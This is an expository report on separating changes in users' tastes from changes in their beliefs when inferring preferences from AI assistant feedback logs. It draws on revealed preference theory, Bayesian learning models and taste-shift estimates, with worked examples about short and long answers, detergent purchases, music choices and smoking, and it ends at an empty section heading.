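# Inferring What Users Stably Want from Feedback Logs When Tastes and Beliefs Both Change

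## Why a changed rating can mean two different things

Companies that run AI assistants record how users react to answers. A user presses a thumbs-up, edits a paragraph before using it, rephrases the question or comes back the next day, and the company stores that reaction with the answer. Engineers use these feedback logs to compare versions of an assistant and to train it. Both uses depend on inferring users' wants from their behavior.

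Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference, and they have argued about it since the 1930s. It works best for a person who doesn't change. When someone who always picked one thing starts to pick another, their tastes may have changed (how much they value the possible outcomes), or their beliefs may have (how likely they think those outcomes are). A plain record of choices often looks the same in both cases, even when the right response would be quite different.

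### What a choice reveals

Paul Samuelson, the economist who began revealed preference theory in 1938, wanted to study consumers without referring to their states of mind. Because choices can be observed and preferences can't, he tried to derive preferences from choices. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman gives the example of a consumer called Mimi: if she takes x when y was also on offer, she must like x at least as much as y. Such choices give a ranking only if they are consistent. The usual test is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that if Mimi chooses x from a menu that includes y, she never chooses only y from any menu that includes both. Economists can prove that someone who obeys the axiom on every menu behaves as if she had one complete ranking and always chose whatever available option ranked highest.

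Hausman thinks many economists read far too much into that proof. His counterexample is Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead in the tomb and takes poison. She is alive and he could elope with her, but he doesn't know that. If choice defines preference, then Romeo prefers death to eloping with Juliet, which is absurd. Hausman concludes that preferences lead to choices only in combination with beliefs, and that we can't infer either one from choice data without an assumption about the other.

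The same problem arises in applied work. One group of economists measured how much Kenyan households would pay to protect their water sources, and calculated from this what parents would pay to protect their children from diarrhea. Hausman points out that the calculation is only as good as its assumption about what the parents believe causes diarrhea. He does not object to the looser and more common use of "revealed preference" for any inference from behavior that also draws on assumptions about beliefs, which is the sense that matters for feedback logs.

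Expected utility theory is the standard way to write down how beliefs and tastes combine. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the probability that the act leads to it:

EU(act) = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the act) × (utility of the outcome)

In expected utility theory, probabilities represent a person's beliefs and utilities represent their tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The walker puts the chance of rain at 60%, and values staying dry while carrying an umbrella at 5, getting wet at 0, and staying dry with free hands at 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the three values are instead 4,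 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella is now worth 4.4 and taking it is worth 4, so the walker leaves it at home.

A better forecast would have had the same effect. If the values stay as they were but the chance of rain drops to 40%, leaving the umbrella is worth 6 and taking it is worth 5. A neighbor would see the walker without an umbrella in either case.

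### What the log holds, and how it trains an assistant

Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgment, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is behavior that an engineer interprets as a judgment, such as a click, an edit, a rephrased request or a return visit.

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) specifies what each log entry contains. People who chat with Meta AI can press and hold an answer to select a Love reaction. Each entry consists of up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest request, the answer, and a 1 if the user gave the reaction or a 0 if not.

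The entry doesn't record what the user believed, such as how likely they thought the answer was to be right, or what happened afterwards. Someone who loves a piece of tax advice in March may find out in June that it was wrong, but the entry will still be 1. A 0 is also hard to interpret, because people who dislike an answer and people who never press buttons both produce one.

Samuelson's method also requires knowing what else the person could have chosen, but the entry records a reaction to only one answer. That reaction gives no direct evidence about the answers the assistant might have given instead. The same problem arises in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), which describes an assistant that writes several drafts and learns to predict how the user would reply to each. A user replies only to the draft on the screen, so the researchers had to ask a simulated user for replies to the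 discarded drafts.

To turn such records into training, engineers usually build a preference model, a program that takes a request and an answer and returns a score. The standard formula, which Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, state for sequences of actions, comes down to this for two whole answers A and B with scores r(A) and r(B):

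P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(α·r(A)) / [exp(α·r(A)) + exp(α·r(B))]

The constant α controls how strongly a difference in scores affects the choice. Equal scores give even odds, and when α is 1, a one-point lead gives A about a 73% chance of being chosen. Engineers adjust the scores until the formula fits the recorded judgments as closely as possible. For reactions to single answers, like Meta's, the model instead predicts the chance of a reaction. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the assistant produces answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

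In practice, companies combine feedback signals. Meta used its Love model alongside one model trained on expert annotators' choices between pairs of answers and another trained to penalize harmful answers. A later Meta paper, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), describes a more cautious approach. Its team built models to predict whether users would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the chat, and found that both agreed well with their main preference model. But users often gave no thumbs-up when the assistant asked an early clarifying question, then gave one to the concrete answer at the end, so the thumbs-up model scored wordy answers above useful questions. After a failed experiment, the team stopped using these predictors as a direct training target and kept them for ranking candidate answers.

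The standard formula has a term for value but none for belief. Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a long road well away from it. Someone who expects the car to drive perfectly will favor the cliff road, while someone who expects it to wobble will favor the detour, even though both want to arrive quickly and safely. When the researchers influenced what study participants believed about an agent's abilities, the participants' stated preferences shifted by a statistically significant amount. An engineer who fitted the standard formula to such judgments would mistake the shift for a change in what people value. Dandekar and colleagues instead propose a formula in which the value of an action depends on what the person judging it thinks the agent will do next.

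### One switch, two causes

Suppose an assistant offers two answers to every question, a short one and a long one with sources, and the user opens one of them. A short answer is worth 10 to the user if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A long answer is always right, but having to read it reduces its value by c, to 10 − c. If the user believes a short answer has probability p of being right, its expected utility is 10p.

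In January, the user believes that short answers are right 90% of the time, and c, the penalty for having to read a long answer, is 3. The short answer scores 9 and the long one 7, so the user opens the short one. In April, the same user opens the long answer to the same sort of question. Two different changes could produce this same log entry. The user may have caught some mistakes in March and now believe that short answers are right only 60% of the time, which lowers the short answer's score to 6, against 7 for the long one. Or the user may have come to like reading sources, which lowers c to 0.5 and raises the long answer's score to 9.5, against 9 for the short one.

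The two users differ in how they would respond to evidence. If both saw credible proof that short answers are right 90% of the time, the user who had lost trust would go back to short answers. The user who likes sources would keep reading them, because they already believed the 90% figure.

| State of the user | Belief p | Reading cost c | Short against long | Opens | Opens after proof of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
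| January | 90% | 3 | 9 against 7 | short | short |
| April, belief fell | 60% | 3 | 6 against 7 | long | short |
| April, cost fell | 90% | 0.5 | 9 against 9.5 | long | long |
| April, both fell | 80% | 1.5 | 8 against 8.5 | long | short |

In the last row, the user really has come to mind reading less, and c is half what it was. Yet after seeing the proof, they go back to short answers, just like the user who only lost trust. The user opens the long answer whenever c is less than 10(1 − p). Proof of 90% accuracy sets p to 0.9, which makes this threshold 1, so the next choice shows only whether c is above or below 1. The test is very useful, but it can miss a real change in taste.

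The same entry in April's log fits three situations that call for different responses. A preference model trained on the log will score long answers higher in all of them. Suppose short answers are right nine times in ten. If the user now minds reading less, long answers are an improvement, worth 9.5 instead of 9. If the user has lost trust in short answers, they get long answers worth 7 when short ones would average 9 by their own values, and seeing the assistant's track record would help them more than longer answers. Now suppose instead that an update has made short answers worse, and they are right only 60% of the time. Then the loss of trust is justified and long answers are the better choice for now, but the accuracy of short answers needs fixing.

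Econometricians call this a problem of identification. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *Identification*, call two explanations observationally equivalent if they imply the same probabilities for all observable data, and a model identifiable if no two distinct explanations in it are equivalent. Even if the model as a whole is not identifiable, a single feature of it can be, provided that all the equivalent explanations agree on that feature. In the example, the choices identify whether c lies above or below 10(1 − p), but they identify neither c nor p.

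This problem differs from noise. If users sometimes hit the wrong button, more data will average out the errors, but ten million more April choices of the same kind would leave p and c exactly as uncertain as one does. Identification has many technical variants, and *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) counts over two dozen terms for it in econometrics. Here it means only that ideal, unlimited data of a given kind would determine a single answer.

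Choices among lotteries might separate tastes from beliefs. Hausman notes that if a person's preferences are stable and satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, an observer of such choices can in principle work out both the person's utilities and their probabilities. The economists Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, illustrate this with a coin flip. A person can bet on heads or tails. If the coin lands on the side they chose, they win a dollar with probability 0.55 for heads or 0.45 for tails. Someone who bets on tails must think tails more likely, as long as a dollar is worth the same to them whichever way the coin lands. Once an observer knows the person's belief, they can infer tastes from other choices. Suppose a person has just seen six heads in a row and believes that tails is "due". If they are offered blueberries on one side of the coin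 and huckleberries on the other, and they put the blueberries on tails, an observer who knows about the mistaken belief can infer that they like blueberries better.

That inference still rests on an assumption about money that cannot be checked from the bets alone. Köszegi and Rabin reply that ordinary revealed preference has always needed similar assumptions. Suppose a woman chooses blueberries over huckleberries. To conclude that someone else should choose blueberries for her, we must assume that her ranking doesn't depend on who chooses. Training on feedback takes the same step, because it uses the reactions and choices users made to shape the answers the assistant selects for them.

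A longer log, like a bigger one, may not show whether a user's tastes or beliefs have changed. *Dynamic Random Utility*, by the economists Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, explains that past choices predict later ones if tastes persist. For example, someone who voted Republican in 2016 is more likely to vote Republican in 2020 than someone who voted Democratic. This can help an analyst find the durable part of a person's behavior. But past choices can also change a person's tastes through habit, or their beliefs through experimentation. A month of long answers might have given April's user a liking for sources, or it might have taught the user how often the short answers had been wrong.

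The assistant changes over the same months because its makers retrain it on the log. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, describe the resulting confusion in systems that recommend videos or products. When such a system gets better at predicting its users, it may have learned about them, they may have changed on their own, or the system may have trained them into more predictable habits. They also complain that researchers in the field use "preference" for beliefs and moods as well as rankings, which makes the confusion harder to spot.

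### What "stable" can mean

Engineers who want to serve more than users' passing whims often say they are looking for stable preferences. The phrase has at least three senses, and a user can have a stable preference in one sense but not in another.

One sense of what a user stably wants is the lasting part of their taste. A user's reading cost might sit near 3 for most of the year and drop to 0.5 in a quiet week. The lasting value is 3, so an assistant would be wrong to switch permanently to long answers after the quiet week. This sense concerns only how long a taste lasts. A person can hold the same taste, and act on it, for years under a false belief.

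Another sense is taste at fixed information, meaning what the person would choose if the information in front of them stayed the same, or if it were correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because they believe fluoride prevents cavities. If they stop believing this, they may well drop the toothpaste, though they care about their teeth as much as before. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey modeled such changes by assigning a fixed value to every way the world might be and letting only the probabilities change. By this standard, the user who lost trust between January and April has a stable preference.

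The remaining sense is what the person endorses later, on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest silently hopes someone will take it away. More information about chips wouldn't help, and the appetite may well return at every party. Ashton and Franklin call the guest's hope a meta-preference, meaning a preference about one's own preferences, and hold that meta-preferences change more slowly than the appetites they concern. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. Philosophers have defined a person's ideally considered preferences as those the person would have after thorough, calm deliberation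 with all the relevant information, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, nobody has an easy way to find out what those are.

The example of short and long answers shows how much the senses of "stable preference" can differ. Suppose a user reads long, sourced answers late every night. For a year, the burden of reading has felt like 0.5 to them at the time, and they know that short answers are right 90% of the time, so their taste for long answers is both lasting and informed. But every morning they think about the lost sleep and put the real burden at 3. If the morning judgment is the one that counts, a year of consistent clicks was misleading evidence of what the user wants. The unqualified phrase "stable preference" is best reserved for a ranking that persists over time and survives better information, and whether the user later endorses that ranking is best treated as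 a further question.

### Five views of the same log

Researchers who look at a change like the one in April disagree about where to start, and their answers fall into five broad views.

- Tastes are stable and information changes: on this view, which the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker made famous in 1977, the analyst should look for what the user learned, or for what became cheaper, before supposing that the user's tastes moved.
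- Tastes change and the change can be measured: what people value does drift, but it tends to stay close to where it recently was, and that persistence leaves a pattern in a long enough record.
- Ordinary choice records cannot separate tastes from beliefs: p and c will fit the same choices in endless combinations, so the analyst has to bring in an assumption or a different kind of data.
- Clicks and approval depart from what people want: as Kleinberg and colleagues argue, even a perfect account of why the user clicked may describe an impulse that the user would rather not have served.
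- Preferences are formed during use: Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a preference on the spot when someone asks for one, and Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that when an experimenter secretly swapped the text that people had preferred for the one they had turned down, 91% of the swaps went unnoticed.

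## The view that tastes are stable and information changes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argue that tastes hardly change and hardly differ between people. People usually take the maxim that there is no disputing about tastes as advice to stop arguing once a disagreement comes down to taste. Stigler and Becker take it to mean that there is nothing to dispute, just as nobody disputes the Rocky Mountains. On their view, an economist who sees behavior change should look for a change in prices, incomes, knowledge or skill, and should keep looking when the first few explanations fail.

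They offered this as a working hypothesis and conceded that nobody could prove it directly. They objected that explaining behavior by a change in tastes ends the inquiry too soon, because such a change could explain any outcome. Explanations based on prices and incomes are more constrained, because a higher price has to reduce the amount people want.

### Music without a change of taste

Stigler and Becker's best-known example comes from Alfred Marshall, who thought that hearing good music strengthens a person's taste for it. They agree that listening makes people want to listen more, but they explain this without a change in taste. In their account, a listener values "music appreciation" rather than hours of music, and produces it from listening time and an acquired skill, called music capital. Each hour of listening adds to this capital, which makes the next hour more rewarding. The value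 the listener puts on appreciation, relative to everything else, stays the same.

What falls is the cost of producing appreciation. Economists call this cost a shadow price, because no shop charges it:

shadow price = (value of an hour × hours needed for one more unit of appreciation) − value of the future listening time that today's practice saves

Suppose an hour is worth $20 to the listener. A novice needs two hours for a unit of appreciation, and the practice saves later time worth $5, so the unit costs $35. Some years later, the same listener needs one hour and the practice saves $3, so the unit costs $17. The listener consumes more appreciation because it has become cheaper. Whether they also spend more hours listening depends on how strongly they respond to the lower price. Each unit now takes half the time, so their hours rise only if they more than double the number of units.

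Using heroin depletes the capital, whereas listening to music builds it. Each unit of euphoria therefore takes more heroin than the last, and consumption of the drug grows only if the user's demand for euphoria barely responds to its cost. From this contrast, Stigler and Becker predict that a tax should have a relatively small effect on the use of addictive drugs like heroin and a relatively large effect on habits like music.

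Music capital is a skill, not a taste or a belief. Beliefs matter in their account of advertising, which follows the same logic as the earlier fluoride toothpaste example. An advertisement that mentions the vitamin C in berries leads buyers to believe that berries give them more health for their money than they had thought, whether or not the claim is true.

So the view covers more than information, and it complicates the earlier example of short and long answers, in which a drop in the effort of reading counted as a change in taste. Stigler and Becker would first ask whether the user had become quicker at reading sources. This matters in practice because a reading skill should carry over to other long documents and fade with disuse, while a fondness for this assistant's long answers need not do either.

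### How experience changes a belief

Stigler and Becker made knowledge an input to what households produce, but they gave no rule for how experience adds to that knowledge. Marketing economists later supplied one in learning models. *Learning Models* (Ching, Erdem and Keane, 2013) surveys this work. In the basic version, tastes are fixed, and choices change because people learn what products are like by using them.

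A buyer doesn't know a brand's true quality. Their belief is a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean m, their best guess, and variance v, their uncertainty. Using the brand once gives an experience x, which equals the true quality plus random noise with variance s. A detergent, for instance, meets easy stains one week and stubborn ones the next. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, then gives:

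new mean = m + [v / (v + s)] × (x − m)

new variance = 1 / (1/v + 1/s)

If a buyer's best guess is 4, with variance 4, and their first experience is 8, with noise variance 4, the weight on the surprise is 4/(4 + 4), or one half. The best guess therefore rises by half of the 4-point surprise, to 6, and the variance falls to 1/(1/4 + 1/4) = 2. The weight is one third for the second experience, one quarter for the third, and one eleventh for the tenth.

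If tastes are stable and information changes, buyers should switch brands less as they gain experience. A single bad box can drive a new buyer to another brand, but it has little effect on someone who has used fifty.

Buyers also switch more early on because they try brands to learn about them. Suppose the buyer could instead choose a familiar brand they know is worth 5. The buyer expects to lose 1 today by trying the new brand, which has an expected quality of 4. But one trial has about a 24% chance of raising their estimate of the new brand above 5, and the option to switch adds about 0.2 to the expected value of each later purchase. A buyer who expects to make at least six more purchases should therefore try the new brand, even if they would learn nothing after the first box.

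Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, shows that such a trial can look much like a change of taste. Alice knows how she feels about the bus but has never used Uber. On what she thinks is her last day of commuting, she takes the bus. During the day she hears that she will be commuting for a few more weeks, and she takes an Uber home. She has learned nothing about Uber in between, but finding out whether she likes it is now more valuable because she can use the answer. This report treats Alice's uncertainty about her own taste as a matter of belief, because it concerns how much she expects to enjoy the ride.

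The formula also implies that a rational learner cannot expect their best guess to drift in a known direction. Before the next experience, the buyer's forecast of x is m, so the expected surprise is zero and so is the expected revision. For example, a buyer who is sure they will rate the brand 6 next month should already rate it 6 today.

This restriction is strong but easy to misapply. It holds from the learner's point of view, and an outsider who knows that the true quality is 8 can predict that a guess of 4 will rise. If a whole population starts out too pessimistic about a product, everyone's estimate may rise without anyone reasoning badly. The restriction also applies to expected quality, not to overall liking for the brand. Suppose a cautious buyer subtracts half a point for each unit of variance. The brand in the example starts at 4 − 2 = 2. An experience exactly as good as expected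 halves the variance, which raises the brand to 4 − 1 = 3. Familiarity alone has made it more attractive, so a steady rise in loyalty doesn't refute the model.

The basic model also implies that the order and timing of experiences don't matter. The buyer's best guess is about 4.7 whether an 8 comes before or after a 2.

### Detergent and music

Erdem and Keane (1996), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, applied this structure to records of household purchases of liquid detergent. According to Ching and colleagues, the data covered 167 households in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, over 51 weeks, and included seven brands, three of them recent arrivals. Television meters recorded which advertisements each household could have seen, and the model treated advertisements as a second, noisier source of evidence about quality.

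The obvious rival was a "loyalty" model, which predicts purchases from an average of past ones, weighted toward the most recent. It is flexible and assumes no theory of learning. The researchers compared the models by a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better. The loyalty model scored 7531. A learning model with shoppers who consider only today's purchase scored 7384, and one with shoppers who plan ahead scored 7378. Models with so much built-in theory usually fit worse than flexible ones, so this result is good evidence for the claim that the number of past experiences matters and their timing doesn't. The learning models also predicted purchases outside the estimation sample better.

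The estimates suggested that shoppers avoided unfamiliar brands because they disliked the risk. In a simulation, raising a household's weekly chance of seeing an advertisement for the brand Surf from 23% to 70% had little effect on the brand's market share for about four months but a substantial effect after seven or eight. Slow accumulation of evidence would produce that delay.

The detergent result is still weaker support for stable tastes than it may appear. All three models held households' underlying tastes fixed, and the loyalty formula is only one way to describe a habit. The researchers also couldn't observe households' experiences with the detergent, so they had to infer them from later purchases.

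A laboratory experiment can fill that last gap. In *Learning by consuming in the lab*, Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026) had 140 people, mostly university students, choose music 50 times in a row. In each round, a subject picked one of four styles, listened to a one-minute sample and rated it on a ten-point scale. For 68 subjects, the styles were familiar (pop and rock, classical, rap and R&B, and jazz and blues). The other 72 chose among traditional music from Africa, America, Europe and Asia. Everyone received 15 euros and a recording of ten tracks selected using their own ratings, which gave them a reason to rate honestly.

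Choices became more concentrated over time, much as the learning model predicts. The researchers measured concentration with an index that equals 0.25 when someone picks the four styles equally often and 1 when they always pick the same one.

| Rounds | Familiar styles | Unfamiliar styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 13–25 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 26–50 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

The early rise was statistically significant in both groups, and the later changes were not. Subjects also became better at predicting what they would enjoy. The average gap between a subject's predicted enjoyment and the model's estimate of their lasting taste shrank from 2.28 points to 0.43 for African music and from 1.88 to 0.50 for pop and rock. Subjects liked classical and jazz more than they had expected to, even though this music was familiar to them.

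Other results fit this view less well. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues estimate that subjects passed over the style they expected to enjoy most in 44.7% of choices among familiar styles and 61.5% among unfamiliar ones. They call this exploration and estimate that it faded over the session. But almost half of the people in the unfamiliar group seemed to choose at random throughout, and listeners who didn't care which style came next would produce the same data. Subjects in that group who explored more in the first twelve rounds gave the same average rating overall, 4.87, as those who explored less.

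Average ratings also fell in the second half, from 5.82 to 5.47 in the familiar group, even though people had by then found the styles they liked. The researchers attribute this to satiation and model it as a bonus that shrinks each time a person hears a style. That is reasonable, but it means enjoyment changed for a reason other than learning. The experiment is good evidence that people learn what they like over an hour or so, but the researchers fitted only models with a fixed underlying taste and did not compare them with one in which the liking itself grows.

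### Whether any change can be called learning

Critics can object that this kind of explanation is too easy. If someone listens to more opera, an economist can say they have acquired opera capital, and if they stop, that the capital has run down. If they buy a useless gadget, the economist can say an advertisement gave them a false belief about it. Stigler and Becker object that changing tastes offer "endless degrees of freedom", but a stock of capital that nobody can observe also offers many. They partly concede this when they call their hypothesis trivial in one sense, because it only recommends applying standard economics as widely as possible.

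They defend the redescription on the grounds that it yields predictions the old description did not. One is that a tax affects harmful and beneficial habits differently. They also show that firms in highly competitive markets can gain from advertising, whereas in the conventional theory such firms cannot. These predictions constrain the theory, though each depends on further assumptions about demand.

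Learning models are easier to refute with data. Erdem, Keane and Sun (2008), in *A Dynamic Model of Brand Choice When Price and Advertising Signal Product*, studied ketchup purchases. One parameter in their model measures how unsure households are about quality before they have any experience, and they estimate it by comparing the choices of experienced and inexperienced households. An estimate of zero would mean that nobody was learning, and the model would reduce to one with fixed beliefs. The claim that timing is irrelevant could also prove false, and economists have tested learning on sequences of purchases, with disputed results.

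The learning model's prediction failed for disposable diapers. First-time parents know little about the brands, so they should try several and then settle. But Che, Erdem and Öncü (2013), in *Consumer Learning and Evolution of Consumer Brand Preferences*, found no decline in switching in the purchase records. They kept the model and added two reasons for parents to keep switching. Babies outgrow their diapers, and a parent who knows a brand's small size has only partial evidence about the next size up, so each size change gives parents a new reason to experiment. Parents may also become more sensitive to price as they grow surer about quality, and then switch to whichever brand is cheap.

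The first addition is fair because it implies that experimentation should cluster around changes of size, which the records could contradict. The second gives up part of the thesis. In this model, sensitivity to price is the weight a household gives to money when it compares brands, so allowing it to change as the baby grows allows a taste to change. The general thesis survives the diaper records only because no purchase record could refute it. Purchase records can show that a particular learning model is wrong about a particular product, so the evidence for stable tastes is only as good as the track record of such models.

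### Reading an assistant's log this way

An engineer who takes this view would check for mundane causes of April's switch to long answers, such as faster loading, before concluding that tastes had changed. The engineer would treat a new user's first long answers as trials, and low use of a new feature in its first weeks as caution.

The view also gives a reason to put more weight on experienced users' ratings. Ching and colleagues explain that in the detergent model, the households whose choices reveal tastes are those with long experience of all the brands, because they have almost nothing left to learn.

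The example of short and long answers shows why. When outcomes are either right or wrong, Bayes' rule can amount to counting. Suppose a newcomer and a veteran both trust short answers 90%, but the newcomer's trust is equivalent to having seen nine right answers out of ten, and the veteran's to ninety out of a hundred. Both then catch five mistakes in a row. The newcomer's estimate drops to 9/15, or 60%. With 3 points deducted for reading a long answer, long answers now score 7 and short ones 6, so the newcomer switches to long answers. The veteran's estimate drops only to 90/105, about 86%, so short answers still score higher, at 8.6 against 7, and the veteran stays with them. The two have identical tastes, and the newcomer switches because of a run of bad luck.

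That steadiness is a drawback when the assistant really changes. If an update cuts the accuracy of short answers to 60%, the newcomer will typically switch after a little over 20 checked answers, and the veteran after a little over 200. An engineer who listened mainly to veterans would be slow to learn of the problem. A new release is like the next diaper size, in that experience with the old version should keep only part of its weight.

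The kind of experience also matters. Users who never find out whether answers were correct learn nothing about their accuracy, so the number of answers a user has checked is a better measure of relevant experience than the number of sessions. Someone who gave up on short answers after two early mistakes may have experience only with long ones, and so never notice that the short ones have improved. In the music model, people are sure to learn their tastes fully only if every style keeps some chance of being picked, which is an argument for occasionally showing users the kind of answer they usually avoid.

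Even when all of this works, what suits experienced users may not suit beginners. In Stigler and Becker's example, a practiced listener gets more from an hour of difficult music than a novice does, though both value music appreciation equally. For the same reason, an assistant trained mainly on ratings from people who have learned to read long, sourced answers well could serve newcomers badly.

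## The view that tastes change and the change can be measured

Someone who gives up smoking after twenty years may now like cigarettes less. Stigler and Becker would look for another explanation, but many economists accept that tastes change, usually gradually, and try to measure by how much. They first check whether a fixed taste could explain a person's purchases. If no single ranking of the options could have produced them, something besides prices and income must have changed, and the size of the mismatch gives some idea of how much.

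### A test for one fixed ranking

The weak axiom, introduced earlier for choices from menus, also applies to shopping, where the menu is everything the shopper can afford. Suppose a shopper spends their leisure money on packs of cigarettes and cinema tickets. In year 1, packs and tickets cost $5 each, and the shopper buys 8 packs and 2 tickets. In year 2, packs still cost $5 but tickets cost $10, and the shopper buys 3 packs and 6 tickets.

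| | Cost of 8 packs, 2 tickets | Cost of 3 packs, 6 tickets | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 prices | $50 | $45 | 8 packs, 2 tickets |
| Year 2 prices | $60 | $75 | 3 packs, 6 tickets |

In year 1, the shopper bought the cigarette-heavy bundle for $50 when the cinema-heavy bundle cost $45. In year 2, they bought the cinema-heavy bundle for $75 when the cigarette-heavy bundle cost $60. Each year they chose the more expensive bundle, so they must have preferred it that year, and no single ranking of the two bundles fits both purchases.

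The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this check to any number of purchases. *Consumer Behaviour and Revealed Preference* (Blundell, 2017) defines bundle A as revealed preferred to bundle B if the shopper bought A when B cost no more, or if a chain of such purchases leads from A to B. The purchases satisfy GARP if, whenever A is revealed preferred to B, the shopper never buys B at prices that make A cheaper.

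The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced all of them. This is also equivalent to finding two numbers for each period, a utility level U and a positive value λ for an extra dollar, such that for every pair of periods s and t:

U(s) ≤ U(t) + λ(t) × (cost of bundle s at period t's prices − amount spent in period t)

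In the example, this requires U(2) ≤ U(1) − 5λ(1) and U(1) ≤ U(2) − 15λ(2). Each year's utility would have to be lower than the other's, so no such numbers exist.

However, the test can miss a change in taste. Suppose the price of packs, rather than tickets, had doubled in year 2. The cinema-heavy bundle would then have cost $60 and the cigarette-heavy one $90, more than the shopper spent. The same switch from cigarettes to cinema would pass the test, even if the shopper had come to hate smoking. A pass therefore shows only that a fixed taste could explain the purchases.

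### The smallest shift that fits

When purchases fail the test, Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, measure how far taste must have moved. They keep a fixed utility function v as a base and let the value of one good, good 1, shift from period to period:

utility in period t = v(everything bought) + α(t) × (quantity of good 1)

The shift α(t) is the amount by which each unit of good 1 is worth more or less than v alone implies. Writing q1 for the quantity of good 1, Afriat's inequality becomes:

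v(s) + α(t) × [q1(s) − q1(t)] ≤ v(t) + λ(t) × (cost of bundle s at period t's prices − amount spent in period t)

A further condition, that α(t) is at most λ(t) times the price of good 1, ensures that more of the good never lowers base utility. If every α is zero, the inequality is Afriat's original one. Adams and colleagues set the first period's α to zero and compute the α's that satisfy every inequality with the smallest sum of squares. If the purchases pass GARP, every α is zero.

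Dividing α by λ converts a taste shift into money. Subtracting the result from the actual price gives what Adams and colleagues call a virtual price, at which someone with the base taste would have bought the same bundle. In the example, the cigarette-heavy bundle must cost more than the other one at year 2's virtual prices. With tickets at $10, a pack's virtual price must therefore be more than $8. The actual price was $5, so the shopper's taste for cigarettes must have fallen by more than $3 a pack.

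These dollar figures need care, because the computer minimizes the shift in units of utility and can also vary λ. If λ is 1 in both years, the smallest shift in the example is 4 units, or $4 a pack. If λ is 0.1 in year 2, the smallest shift is only 1.3 units, but that amounts to $13 a pack. The direction of the shift is the same in both cases, so it is more trustworthy than the size in dollars.

Adams and colleagues also prove that if the quantity of good 1 is different in every period, changes in taste for that good alone can explain any set of purchases, which limits the whole approach. A high enough virtual price makes good 1 dominate the cost of every bundle, so bundles with more of it always cost more, and ranking bundles by that quantity alone never produces a contradiction. If some quantities repeat, as when a person buys no cigarettes for several years, the model can still explain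 the purchases as long as the person's purchases of all other goods in those years satisfy GARP.

Finding taste shifts that fit the data is therefore not evidence that tastes changed. The method also cannot establish which taste changed. A growing taste for cinema, worth more than $3.75 extra per ticket, would explain the example just as well as a declining taste for cigarettes. The analyst has to choose the good beforehand, and Adams and colleagues chose tobacco because people had become much more aware of its dangers.

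### British smokers from 1980 to 2000

Their data came from the UK's Family Expenditure Survey, which recorded the spending of about 7,000 households a year. They used every second year from 1980 to 2000, partly to give smoking habits time to weaken between observations. Among people aged 25 to 35 in 1980, they compared those who had left school by 15 with those who had stayed longer. Within each group, they studied light, moderate and heavy smokers, defined as the 55th, 65th and 75th percentiles of tobacco's share of spending.

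The survey questioned different households each time, so the researchers had to assume that changes in taste did not reorder the people within a group. They also had to deal with rising incomes. When people can afford more of everything each year, their later purchases were mostly out of reach earlier, and the test has little to compare. The researchers therefore estimated what each group would have bought with just enough money to afford the previous period's bundle. The estimated shares of spending on tobacco were:

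| Smokers | Left school by 15: 1980 | 2000 | Stayed longer: 1980 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 6.7% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Moderate | 8.3% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Heavy | 10.7% | 9.4% | 7.1% | 2.5% |

Tobacco also became much more expensive relative to other goods over these years, but Adams and colleagues found that the price rise alone could not explain the fall in any group. They did not calculate what percentages of the fall were due to price and to taste. The more educated groups moved further away from tobacco, and the difference was statistically significant for light and moderate smokers but not for heavy ones. For less educated heavy smokers, the estimated shift was indistinguishable from zero in several periods.

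When the researchers repeated the analysis separately for light and heavy drinkers, the taste for tobacco had still typically changed less among less educated smokers. But the difference was statistically significant only for moderate smokers who drank little. Among people who both smoked and drank heavily, that taste had hardly changed, whatever their education.

The comparison by education is harder to interpret because the method uses a single base utility function for all groups and takes the taste of less educated heavy smokers in 1980 as the starting point. A group that had always smoked less would show a negative shift from the first year, even if its taste never changed. The gap between education groups therefore combines differences that already existed in 1980 with any change over the next twenty years.

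### When news counts as taste

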